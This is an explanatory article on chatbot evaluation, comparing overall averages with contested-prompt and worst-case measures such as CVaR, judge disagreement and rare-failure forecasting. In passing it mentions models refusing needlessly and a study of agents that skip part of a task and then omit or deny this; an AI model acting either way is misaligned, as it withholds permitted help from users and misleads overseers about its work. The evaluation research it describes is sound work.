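# Evaluating chatbots on contested and worst-case prompts instead of by overall average

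## What a chatbot evaluation measures, and the kinds of disagreement in it

A chatbot evaluation tests how well a language model answers what people ask it. An evaluator sends the model a fixed set of prompts, has people or another model score the answers, and usually publishes one number, the average score over all prompts. Developers use these averages to compare versions of a model, and leaderboards rank competing products by them.

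A chatbot's average score over hundreds of prompts can stay high while it fails on a small group of them. People disagree about how a chatbot should answer some of those prompts, such as political questions, matters of taste, and requests that some people would want it to refuse and others would not. Other prompts have an answer nearly everyone would accept, but the model gets them wrong. Evaluators disagree about whether to report such prompts separately, test on them alone, or remove them, and much of this disagreement depends on how the scores are produced.

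### From prompts to one number

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on shared testing methods, describes the usual sequence. The evaluator decides what to measure and why, chooses a set of test items (here, prompts), and fixes a protocol for the prompts' wording, the model's settings and the scoring method before starting the full run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work similarly and makes analysis and reporting a separate stage.

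A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but most of what people ask a chatbot requires a person or a language model to judge the answer. A *rater* is a person who scores an answer or chooses between two answers. An *LLM judge* is a language model that does the same, often with a rubric, which is a set of scoring levels with written criteria for each. LLM judges are far cheaper than raters, but NAAIMES advises evaluators to check them against human judgements on a representative sample.

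In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a public benchmark. A third model, GPT-4.1, judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position. Each verdict was one of five labels, which Yorke coded from −2 (strong preference for o3-mini) to 2 (strong preference for GPT-4.1 mini). A prompt's score was the average of its two verdicts, so a tie (0) in one order and a slight preference for GPT-4.1 mini (1) in the other gave 0.5. Yorke then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a tie counts as 50, and averaged them over the prompts. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50.

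That number depends on several scoring choices. Yorke treated the five labels as equally spaced, whereas Arena-Hard's method counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. Results from repeated attempts also depend on the scoring rule. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five passes if any success counts but fails if a majority is required, so NAAIMES asks evaluators to state the rule they used.

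NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a statistical publication from February 2026, distinguishes two things an average score can estimate: a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, and its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. Neither estimate describes the model's worst results, so NAAIMES ties the choice of statistic to its purpose, with a mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

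### Three things that go by the name of disagreement

**Rater disagreement** means that different people judge the same answers differently. For example, when asked "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", one chatbot gave 356 words of factors to consider, and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters split over which answer was better, and neither side clearly made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, took this example from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each. They found diverging preferences on about 39% of its pairs, and on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a similar collection with three to five raters per pair. These figures exclude pairs for which no rater had more than a slight preference.

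In a sample of split votes checked by hand, length was a factor in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Some splits concerned refusals. For example, when asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model declined to endorse any and the other gave a list. But a split vote does not always reflect a difference in standards. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref splits and 24% of the HelpSteer2 splits, and raters can miss an error or differ over how much it matters.

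A *contested prompt* is therefore one on which careful raters would still split over the better answer, however many of them an evaluator asked. A split among three or five raters is weak evidence of that. Even *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which had dozens of ratings per conversation, listed separating sincere disagreement from rater error as unfinished work. On some subjects, the case for real differences is still strong. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a study of conversational replies, a fixed panel of experts rated every response and agreed unanimously on only about half. One kind of rater found a short reply to someone in distress cold, while another found it properly restrained.

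How contested a prompt appears also depends on which answers the raters see. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports how much expert raters disagreed about mental-health answers from four models. On the boundaries criterion, the disagreement score was 0.921 for GPT-5's answers and 0.758 for Grok-4's, the next highest. An evaluator who uses one model's answers to label prompts as contested may therefore get a different list with another model's answers.

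**Model disagreement** means that different models answer the same prompt in substantively different ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested for it with artificial requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that a move to the cloud "will definitely save us 50% on IT costs", with no caveats. A model can follow the instruction or protect the business from a promise that nobody can guarantee. The researchers collected answers from twelve models, and an automated procedure rated each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

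The researchers set the threshold for wide divergence at a standard deviation of 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models differed by 3 or more points on every prompt above the threshold. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 prompts showed wide divergence. That share is high, but the researchers had written the prompts to produce conflict.

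Models can disagree on prompts where people would agree. Some of the splits in that study came from one model refusing needlessly, and raters might well agree to mark those refusals down. Models with similar training could also give near-identical answers to a question that divides the public.

**Run-to-run variation** is a change in one model's answer, or one judge's verdict, when the same test is repeated. Suppose the prompt is "Write a function that removes duplicates from a list", and two models produce working code. An LLM judge may pick the first answer on one run and return a tie on the next. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, reduces this variation but does not eliminate it.

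Yorke's three runs used that setting. The average moved by about one point, yet 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled out. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43.4% of prompts where the two answers had come out exactly level in a separate run, compared with about 5% where the judge had shown a clear preference.

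Other studies, on different tasks, found that judges changed their verdicts less often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 answer pairs ten times each. The verdict differed 6.4% of the time on average, but it stayed the same for 40 of the pairs, and the overall winner never changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found 13.6% with two older, smaller judges on 29 deliberately close pairs, at a higher temperature. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Yorke counted prompts whose verdicts changed between two runs, while Yagubyan measured the share of votes outside the majority. Judges are considerably more consistent when the question is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge decided whether a model that skipped part of its task had admitted this, left it out or claimed the opposite. All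 eight verdicts were identical in 91.1% of 774 cases.

The model being tested also varies between attempts, and a good average can hide the kind of variation. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about small data tables and a set about formal logic. Results on the same question varied more between attempts in the logic set, while results in the table set varied more from one question to another, which suggests that the models kept getting particular table questions wrong. Anyone looking for a model's weak spots would want to know which pattern produced the average.

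### Putting a number on disagreement

A *disagreement score* measures how much raters, or models, disagree about one prompt. For example, five raters comparing answers A and B disagree if three vote for A and two vote for B.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Possible range with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share of votes | 2 ÷ 5 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) | 0.97 bits | 0 to 1 bit |
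| Standard deviation, with A = 1 and B = 0 | √(0.6 × 0.4) | 0.49 | 0 to 0.5 |

(Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians do when they treat the raters as a sample, gives a standard deviation of 0.55.) All three scores are near the top of their range, so the prompt looks almost maximally divisive. If one rater in the minority switched, the split would be 4 to 1 and the entropy would fall to 0.72.

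With two options, the three scores always rank prompts in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. The choice matters on a rating scale because only the standard deviation reflects how far apart the ratings are. If three raters give an answer 5 out of 5 and two give it 4, the minority share is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.49. If the two dissenters give it 1 instead, the standard deviation rises to 1.96, while the minority share and the entropy stay the same.

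None of these formulas depends on where the votes came from. Yagubyan applied the minority share to fifty repeated verdicts from a single judge and called it the flip rate, but the same calculation on votes from fifty people would measure something else. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that entropy in a model's own answers may reflect real disagreement among people or uncertainty with no basis in human views.

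*Chance-corrected agreement* describes a whole set of prompts and cannot be computed from one 3-to-2 vote. Two raters who tossed coins would still agree half the time, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of questions, but chance alone would have produced about 51%, so kappa was 0.51. For human raters, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the measure to three or more raters, was 0.42 when Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three LLM judges decide whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models.

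Low agreement between two LLM judges should be compared with how well each agrees with itself across reruns, which is also imperfect. In Yorke's data, GPT-4.1 agreed with its own reruns at a kappa of 0.763, while pairs of different judges ranged from 0.435 to 0.549, so run-to-run variation explains only part of the disagreement between judges. High agreement among judges also doesn't prove that people agree. In *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional-support conversations with five human raters, pairs of LLM judges agreed 85.9% of the time on average. The judges matched the human preference in 78.7% of comparisons, but in 61.3% of the emotionally ambiguous ones, where the human raters had no clear consensus.

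### Contested prompts and tail prompts

The *tail* is the worst-scoring fraction of a model's results, or failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Whether a prompt is contested depends on people's judgments, while whether it is in the tail depends on how one model performs, so a prompt can be either, both or neither.

| | The model answers well | The model answers badly (tail) |
|---|---|---|
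| **Careful raters would agree** | A user describes a stroke, and the chatbot urges emergency care | A user describes a less obvious emergency, and the chatbot recommends waiting |
| **Careful raters would split (contested)** | "Should the city expand car-free streets?", with the main positions set out accurately | The same question, with an answer that rests on an invented statistic |

The upper row has a real counterpart in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The study gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 patient scenarios written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses. Three independent doctors had used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of care for each scenario, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. The tool handled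 textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended too low a level of care in 52% of all emergency cases, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The patients were simulated, so this figure doesn't estimate harm to real ones. If such emergencies made up one prompt in a hundred and the model answered everything else correctly, its overall pass rate would still be 99.5%.

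A political question may be far more common than a medical emergency and cause no comparable failure, but people don't agree on which answer to it is better. In practice, contested prompts can be confused with worst-case ones. An answer to a contested prompt may score badly only because the few people who rated it happened to lean the other way, so a list of a model's lowest scores can include many answers that another panel would have liked.

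Evaluators who accept all of this still disagree about how to evaluate chatbots. Some keep the overall average because it describes typical performance and uses every prompt. Others measure the tail, for instance through CVaR (the average score within a stated worst fraction of results), because rare failures can do the most harm. Some would test only on contested prompts, where a model's choices show whose standards it follows. Others would remove contested prompts from general evaluations, because marking one response as better when people have no agreed preference penalises models for a reasonable choice.

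## The case for the overall average

Most people choosing a chatbot want to know how well it will answer the kinds of prompts they send. If an evaluator draws prompts at random from everything users send, the average score estimates how well the chatbot will answer the next one. Common requests count for more than rare ones because they appear more often in the sample, so nobody has to decide how much each kind matters.

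Suppose 60% of real prompts ask for help with writing and 40% ask factual questions. A model that averages 90 on writing prompts and 70 on factual questions has an overall average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 80, which is too low because users send more writing prompts than factual questions. The 82 is an average over prompts rather than users, so someone who sends fifty prompts a day counts fifty times as much as someone who sends one.

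The best-known attempt to sample prompts this way is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site suggests no prompts, because the researchers wanted a varied set that resembled real use. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026, the site's text ranking listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

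These prompts are still not a random sample of all chatbot use. Arena's visitors have chosen to compare chatbots, and the site advises them to leave out sensitive information, so questions about someone's own medical results are probably rarer there than elsewhere. More votes from the same kinds of visitor reduce random error but don't bring in people who never visit, although Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the ranking "more reliable and representative".

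### Turning votes into a ranking

A vote records only which of two answers one person preferred, and most models have faced different opponents. To put them all on one scale, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, written ξ. The probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

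Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1.1 raises the stronger model's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Arena chooses the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beat B in 75 of 100 votes, and B beat C in 75 of 100. The best fit places A 1.1 above B and B 1.1 above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even though no one has compared A with C. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists both this condition and the condition that the comparisons come from an unbiased sample.

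The calculation counts a tie as half a win for each model, using the weights set out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Arena shows some models more often than others, particularly new and leading ones, so it gives more weight to votes on pairs it rarely shows. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. An uneven mix of prompts would need a separate correction.

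Arena reports each model's strength on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. In November 2026 the top model led the second by 7 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of votes between them.

A Bradley-Terry rating pools votes in much the same way as a mean. A model that wins on coding and loses on poetry gets one strength for both. Merging every comparison into one number is "necessarily lossy" (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) because a model's rating against a close rival also depends on how it did against all the other models.

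But votes collected this way can support little besides an overall average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 items from Arena, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. A single vote on a prompt can't show whether other people would have voted differently, so evaluators can't use it to identify contested prompts. Pooling the votes over thousands of prompts can still show which model people prefer.

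### How the error shrinks with more prompts

The average also uses every score, which makes it more precise than a result from part of the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. The *standard error* measures how much the average typically varies from one draw to another:

standard error = √(variance of the scores ÷ number of prompts)

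When each answer either passes or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 80%, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin (1.96 × standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | ±15.7 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 6,400 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, so an evaluator who kept only the 25 most contested prompts from a set of 500 would raise it from 1.8 points to 8, assuming the same pass rate. Arena's margins shrink similarly as votes increase. One version of its text ranking gave ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes, ±5 for one with 20,779 and ±3 for one with 84,375.

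The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Questions about the same passage aren't independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Prompts from a single user or conversation could cause the same problem in a chatbot evaluation.

Evaluators can also gain precision without adding prompts. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. If an evaluator compares only their overall scores, the models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem removes much of the variation, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. Averaging several answers to each problem removes more, and together the two steps reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Repeated answers can't correct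 for an unlucky choice of problems, though, because they only reduce variation in what the model writes.

### Fewer choices to exploit

An evaluator who can report any subset of prompts can keep searching for a subset on which a particular model does better. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares them on twenty separate subsets, testing each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one subset shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Deciding before the results come in that every prompt counts prevents this kind of selection.

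The overall average doesn't rule out every kind of selection. Arena lets developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and then choose which to release. If ten versions were equally good, the highest of their ten scores would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high by chance. Arena therefore marks such a score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Evaluators who use an LLM judge also choose the judge and its instructions, which affect the average.

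### Stable averages and unstable judgements

Defenders of the average can cite Yorke's three identical runs of Arena-Hard's LLM judge. The result changed on a fifth of the prompts, while the average moved by about a point. Most of the changes were small, into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* supports the same argument with more models. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models with a fixed baseline on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and repeated the comparison ten times. On average, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts, but the top one, top three and top five contained the same models every time.

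Results on single prompts are steadier when a program can check the answers. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), three models had to call the right software functions in 150 tasks. Over ten reruns, at most 2.7% of the tasks ever changed between pass and fail. Harmless rewording of the requests changed more results. The reported spread implies that up to about 4% differed between two wordings, though each model's accuracy moved by two points or less. Much of the instability in Yorke's study may therefore come from asking a language model to choose between two similar answers.

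A stable average can still put models with similar scores in the wrong order. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in three runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. A perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many pairs unresolved. Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that this calls for more prompts.

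Yorke found that results on individual prompts depend on the judge, a problem that more prompts wouldn't remove. In May 2026 she replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and kept the prompts, answers and instructions the same. The average moved by 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19.0 percentage points more than in a repeat run with GPT-4.1. The two judges picked opposite winners on 7.9% of prompts.

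The average barely moved because it depends only on the net change. Suppose a judge calls 200 of 500 prompts a tie, and a new judge gives model A a slight win on 100 of them and model B a slight win on the other 100. The outcome changes on 40% of prompts, but the average stays the same.

Changes can cancel like this because a judge is inconsistent or because two judges apply different standards. An evaluator can reduce the effect of inconsistency by running the judge several times and combining the verdicts. Repeating the test won't remove a difference in standards, and the average won't show it. Yorke ran Gemini only once, so part of the 19.0-point excess may come from Gemini's own inconsistency.

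A better-controlled comparison in the same study kept GPT-4.1 as the judge but told it to put accuracy first. Yorke ran the new instructions twice. The average fell by 0.49 points, too little to distinguish from no change, while 26.9% of prompts changed outcome. That was 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain (95% interval 4.4 to 9.1), so the instructions changed some of the judgements.

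Other changes also moved the average. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered it by 3.97 points. Giving GPT-4.1 shorter instructions and asking for a verdict without its reasoning lowered it by 4.09 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. Yorke also deliberately picked two nearly equal models, which makes changes in outcome more likely than they would be between a strong model and a weak one.

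Neither a stable average nor a stable verdict proves that the judge is right. Yorke had no correct answers to compare with, except on a few prompts she could check by hand. One was a programming problem with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, but in the May run GPT-4.1 gave a decisive win to the program that failed. Gemini and Claude both preferred the one that worked. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, but a difference of 0.18 points between two judges' averages wouldn't reveal this one.

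### When a gain can offset a loss

Even with perfect judgements, the case for the average depends on the assumption that a gain on one prompt can make up for a loss on another. If an update improves a model's answers to 100 recipe requests by one point each and worsens its answers to 10 questions about drug doses by 10 points each, the average doesn't change. On Arena, a vote about a joke counts as much as a vote about tax advice, and neither records how bad the losing answer was.

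An overall average assumes that better answers to some prompts make up for worse answers to others. For many purposes this is reasonable. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails will get some better drafts and some worse ones after an update, and cares mostly about the overall effect. The assumption is harder to defend when one person gets a better recipe and another gets the wrong dose for a medicine, or when a loss is too serious for any number of small gains to make up for it. A rare failure will hardly change the average, even if it is serious.

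A defender of the overall average can argue that the problem is how answers are scored. If a dangerous answer loses 1,000 points instead of 10, the average will reflect it, and the evaluator can still use every prompt. But someone has to choose that penalty, so the frequency of real requests no longer determines how much each kind of prompt matters. Rare, very large penalties also increase the variance of the scores, so the evaluator needs many more prompts to reach the same precision.

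## The case for measuring the worst results

A model can pass nearly 95% of a test while failing half the prompts of one kind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are of a difficult kind, such as questions about drug interactions, and two models have these pass rates:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary prompts | 95% | 97% | 2 points to B | 0.9 points |
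| 50 difficult prompts | 90% | 50% | 40 points to A | 8.2 points |
| All 1,000 prompts | 94.75% | 94.65% | 0.1 points to A | 1.0 point |

The overall gap is a tenth of its standard error, so the test can't show which model has the higher average. On the difficult prompts the gap is nearly five standard errors, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 56 points. (These figures treat the two models' results as independent. Comparing them prompt by prompt would usually give smaller standard errors.)

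Model B is the better choice for someone who never asks a difficult question. The two models' averages would be equal if difficult prompts made up 4.8% of the test, so a slightly different mix of prompts would reverse the ranking.

### Finding the weak group

An evaluator can report the 50 prompts separately only after noticing that they belong together. Most benchmarks lack the right labels, so Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) look for the groups automatically in *The Flaw of Averages*. For each model, they group questions that lead it to assign similar probabilities to the possible next words. They try between 2 and 20 groups, keep the number that separates the questions most cleanly, and calculate the model's accuracy in each group.

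They then summarise the results in a measure called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. Each group gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the questions × e^(−((group accuracy − overall accuracy) ÷ b)²)

The number b sets how quickly a group's weight falls as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure. The researchers rescale the weights to add up to 1, calculate their entropy, and divide it by the highest value possible for that number of groups. HARMONY is low when one group dominates the benchmark or when many groups have accuracies far from the overall figure.

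Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others and measured accuracy again. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, accuracy stayed fairly stable. On PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, it shifted substantially and often significantly. The procedure removed a larger share of questions, up to half, from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Removing more questions would tend to move scores more anyway, although the paper includes a check on the removal rate. In a separate test of two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped early in training and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy changed only slightly.

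HARMONY can still fail to distinguish models A and B. If the ordinary and difficult prompts are the two groups, both models score about 0.08, because the formula sets b from the spread of the group accuracies. A wider gap produces a larger b, which cancels the gap's effect on the score. Two groups of equal size always give a HARMONY of 1, even if a model passes every question in one and none in the other. The measure is more informative with more groups, but it describes how evenly a model performs, not how badly it does in its weakest group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside accuracy, as a complement to results for each group.

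### Quantiles, worst-k averages and CVaR

An evaluator who has no groups to compare can still sort the scores and look at the lowest. Suppose model C scores 7 out of 10 on each of ten prompts, while model D scores 8.5 on eight of them and 1 on the other two. Both average 7 overall, but on the worst fifth of their results, C still averages 7 while D averages 1.

There are three common ways to describe the low end:

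- A *quantile* is the score below which a stated fraction of results falls. The 10% quantile is 7 for model C and 1 for model D.
- A *worst-k average* is the mean of the k lowest scores. With k = 2, it is 7 for C and 1 for D.
- *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the mean of a stated worst fraction. At the 20% level, it equals the worst-two average here, but an evaluator can use the same level on a test of any size.

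A quantile doesn't reflect how bad the results beyond it are. If a model's two lowest scores change from 4 and 4 to 0 and 4, the second-lowest score is still 4, but the average of the two falls from 4 to 2.

Sometimes the worst fraction ends partway through a set of tied scores. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 4% of results score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% contains all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to fill the remaining 6%, so CVaR is (4 × 0 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.3. The overall mean is 0.92.

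CVaR adds much less when every answer simply passes or fails. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if results below the maximum are rarer than the chosen level α, CVaR depends only on the mean:

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum score) ÷ α

Models A and B each fail slightly more than 5% of prompts. At the 10% level, A's CVaR (its average score on its worst 10% of prompts) is (0.9475 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1 = 47.5%, and B's is 46.5%. This gap is ten times the gap between their overall averages, but its standard error is also ten times as large, and the scores don't show that B's failures are concentrated in one kind of prompt. At the 5% level, both models score zero because all of their worst 5% of prompts are failures.

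The evaluator can recover the difference by sending each prompt many times and using its pass rate as the score. If model A passes each difficult prompt 90% of the time and model B passes each one 50% of the time, their worst 5% of prompts average 90% and 50%. (HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, also uses repeated answers, but keeps the worst of k answers to each prompt.)

### Different prompts, and some bad luck

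CVaR selects a different set of prompts for each model. One model's worst 5% might be mostly tax questions and another's mostly requests for medical advice. This is useful to a developer looking for problems to fix, but it makes a comparison harder to interpret, because a higher CVaR doesn't mean a model did better on the same questions. To compare two models on identical prompts, an evaluator has to choose the set in advance, for example by picking a subject or using the prompts that earlier models found hardest.

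The lowest scores are also partly bad luck. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts equally well, with a true average score of 7 on each, but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The ten lowest scores will average about 5.3. If the evaluator sends those ten prompts again, the new scores will average about 7.

A simple check is to choose the prompts using one set of results and score them using fresh answers. The new average is a fair estimate for the chosen prompts, though they may not be the model's true worst ones. A judge that changes its verdict between runs causes the same problem as a model that changes its answer, so the second set needs fresh verdicts too.

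### Spending more of the budget on the tail

Measuring the worst results by ordinary sampling takes many model calls, because the worst 1% of 1,000 results is only ten. Bourigault and colleagues tried to use the same number of calls more efficiently in tasks with several steps, such as answering a question and then reviewing the answer several times.

Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling, requires the evaluator to be able to restart the task from any intermediate point. The evaluator first runs a small pilot to estimate how much the uncertainty at each point affects CVaR, then makes most of the remaining calls at the points with the largest effect. The final estimate uses only the results of these new calls. If the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome, the evaluator may make too few calls at the point where it occurs. An "anchored" version reduces this risk by averaging the pilot's allocation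 with one based on how often the task reaches each point.

In CliffWalking, a small simulated grid with a cliff, the basic method reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with complete runs using the same amount of computation. The researchers also tested six language models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, letting each model answer and revise over six calls. The basic method did worse than dividing the calls equally for two of the six models, with 38% and 77% more error. The anchored version had only 6% to 9% as much error as equal division for all six.

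On financial questions with Phi-4-mini, the anchored version had 29% to 64% of the error of complete six-call reviews. Complete runs did better with Qwen3-4B, in shorter reviews. Qwen's errors were rare enough that CVaR depended almost entirely on the mean, so a method designed for the tail could offer little improvement. All of these tests used recorded model responses, which let the researchers calculate the true CVaR but left out the cost of calling a live model.

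### Failures that never appear in the test

CVaR describes the worst results an evaluator has seen, but a serious failure may be so rare that an ordinary test contains none. If a chatbot fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

A test without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

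95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. For a service with 5 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 15,000 failures a day. The real number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 15,000. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 15 million prompts with no failures. A single failure in n prompts raises the bound from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

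The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the scorer recognises every failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models receive billions of queries each day, while a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands. Even if the test prompts match real ones perfectly, an evaluation that small can miss failures that occur in deployment.

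### Forecasting from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that hadn't yet occurred in testing. They estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour, because a single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. If a query produces a safe answer 999 times out of 1,000, its elicitation probability is 0.1%, and one test would almost certainly miss the failure.

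In larger samples the highest elicitation probability tends to rise, and the researchers found that it often rises in a regular way. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the top probability by a roughly constant factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

| Position of the query | Negative natural logarithm | Elicitation probability |
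|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results rather than through two points. An evaluator could then use 1,000 queries to forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

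To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and checking full answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across sample sizes and models, the average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the ten riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model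 too early.

Small risks can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 63%. An evaluator who looked only for prompts that reliably cause failures would miss this risk.

These forecasts give a rough idea of scale, which a test with no failures can't provide. But they depend on the ten highest results, so a different sample can change them considerably. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, and the researchers didn't test what happens when users start sending different kinds of queries.

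### Estimating small probabilities directly

Other researchers estimate the probability of rare results by deliberately producing more of them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured two ways a model can waste computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to a short prompt, and repeating itself almost endlessly. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret.

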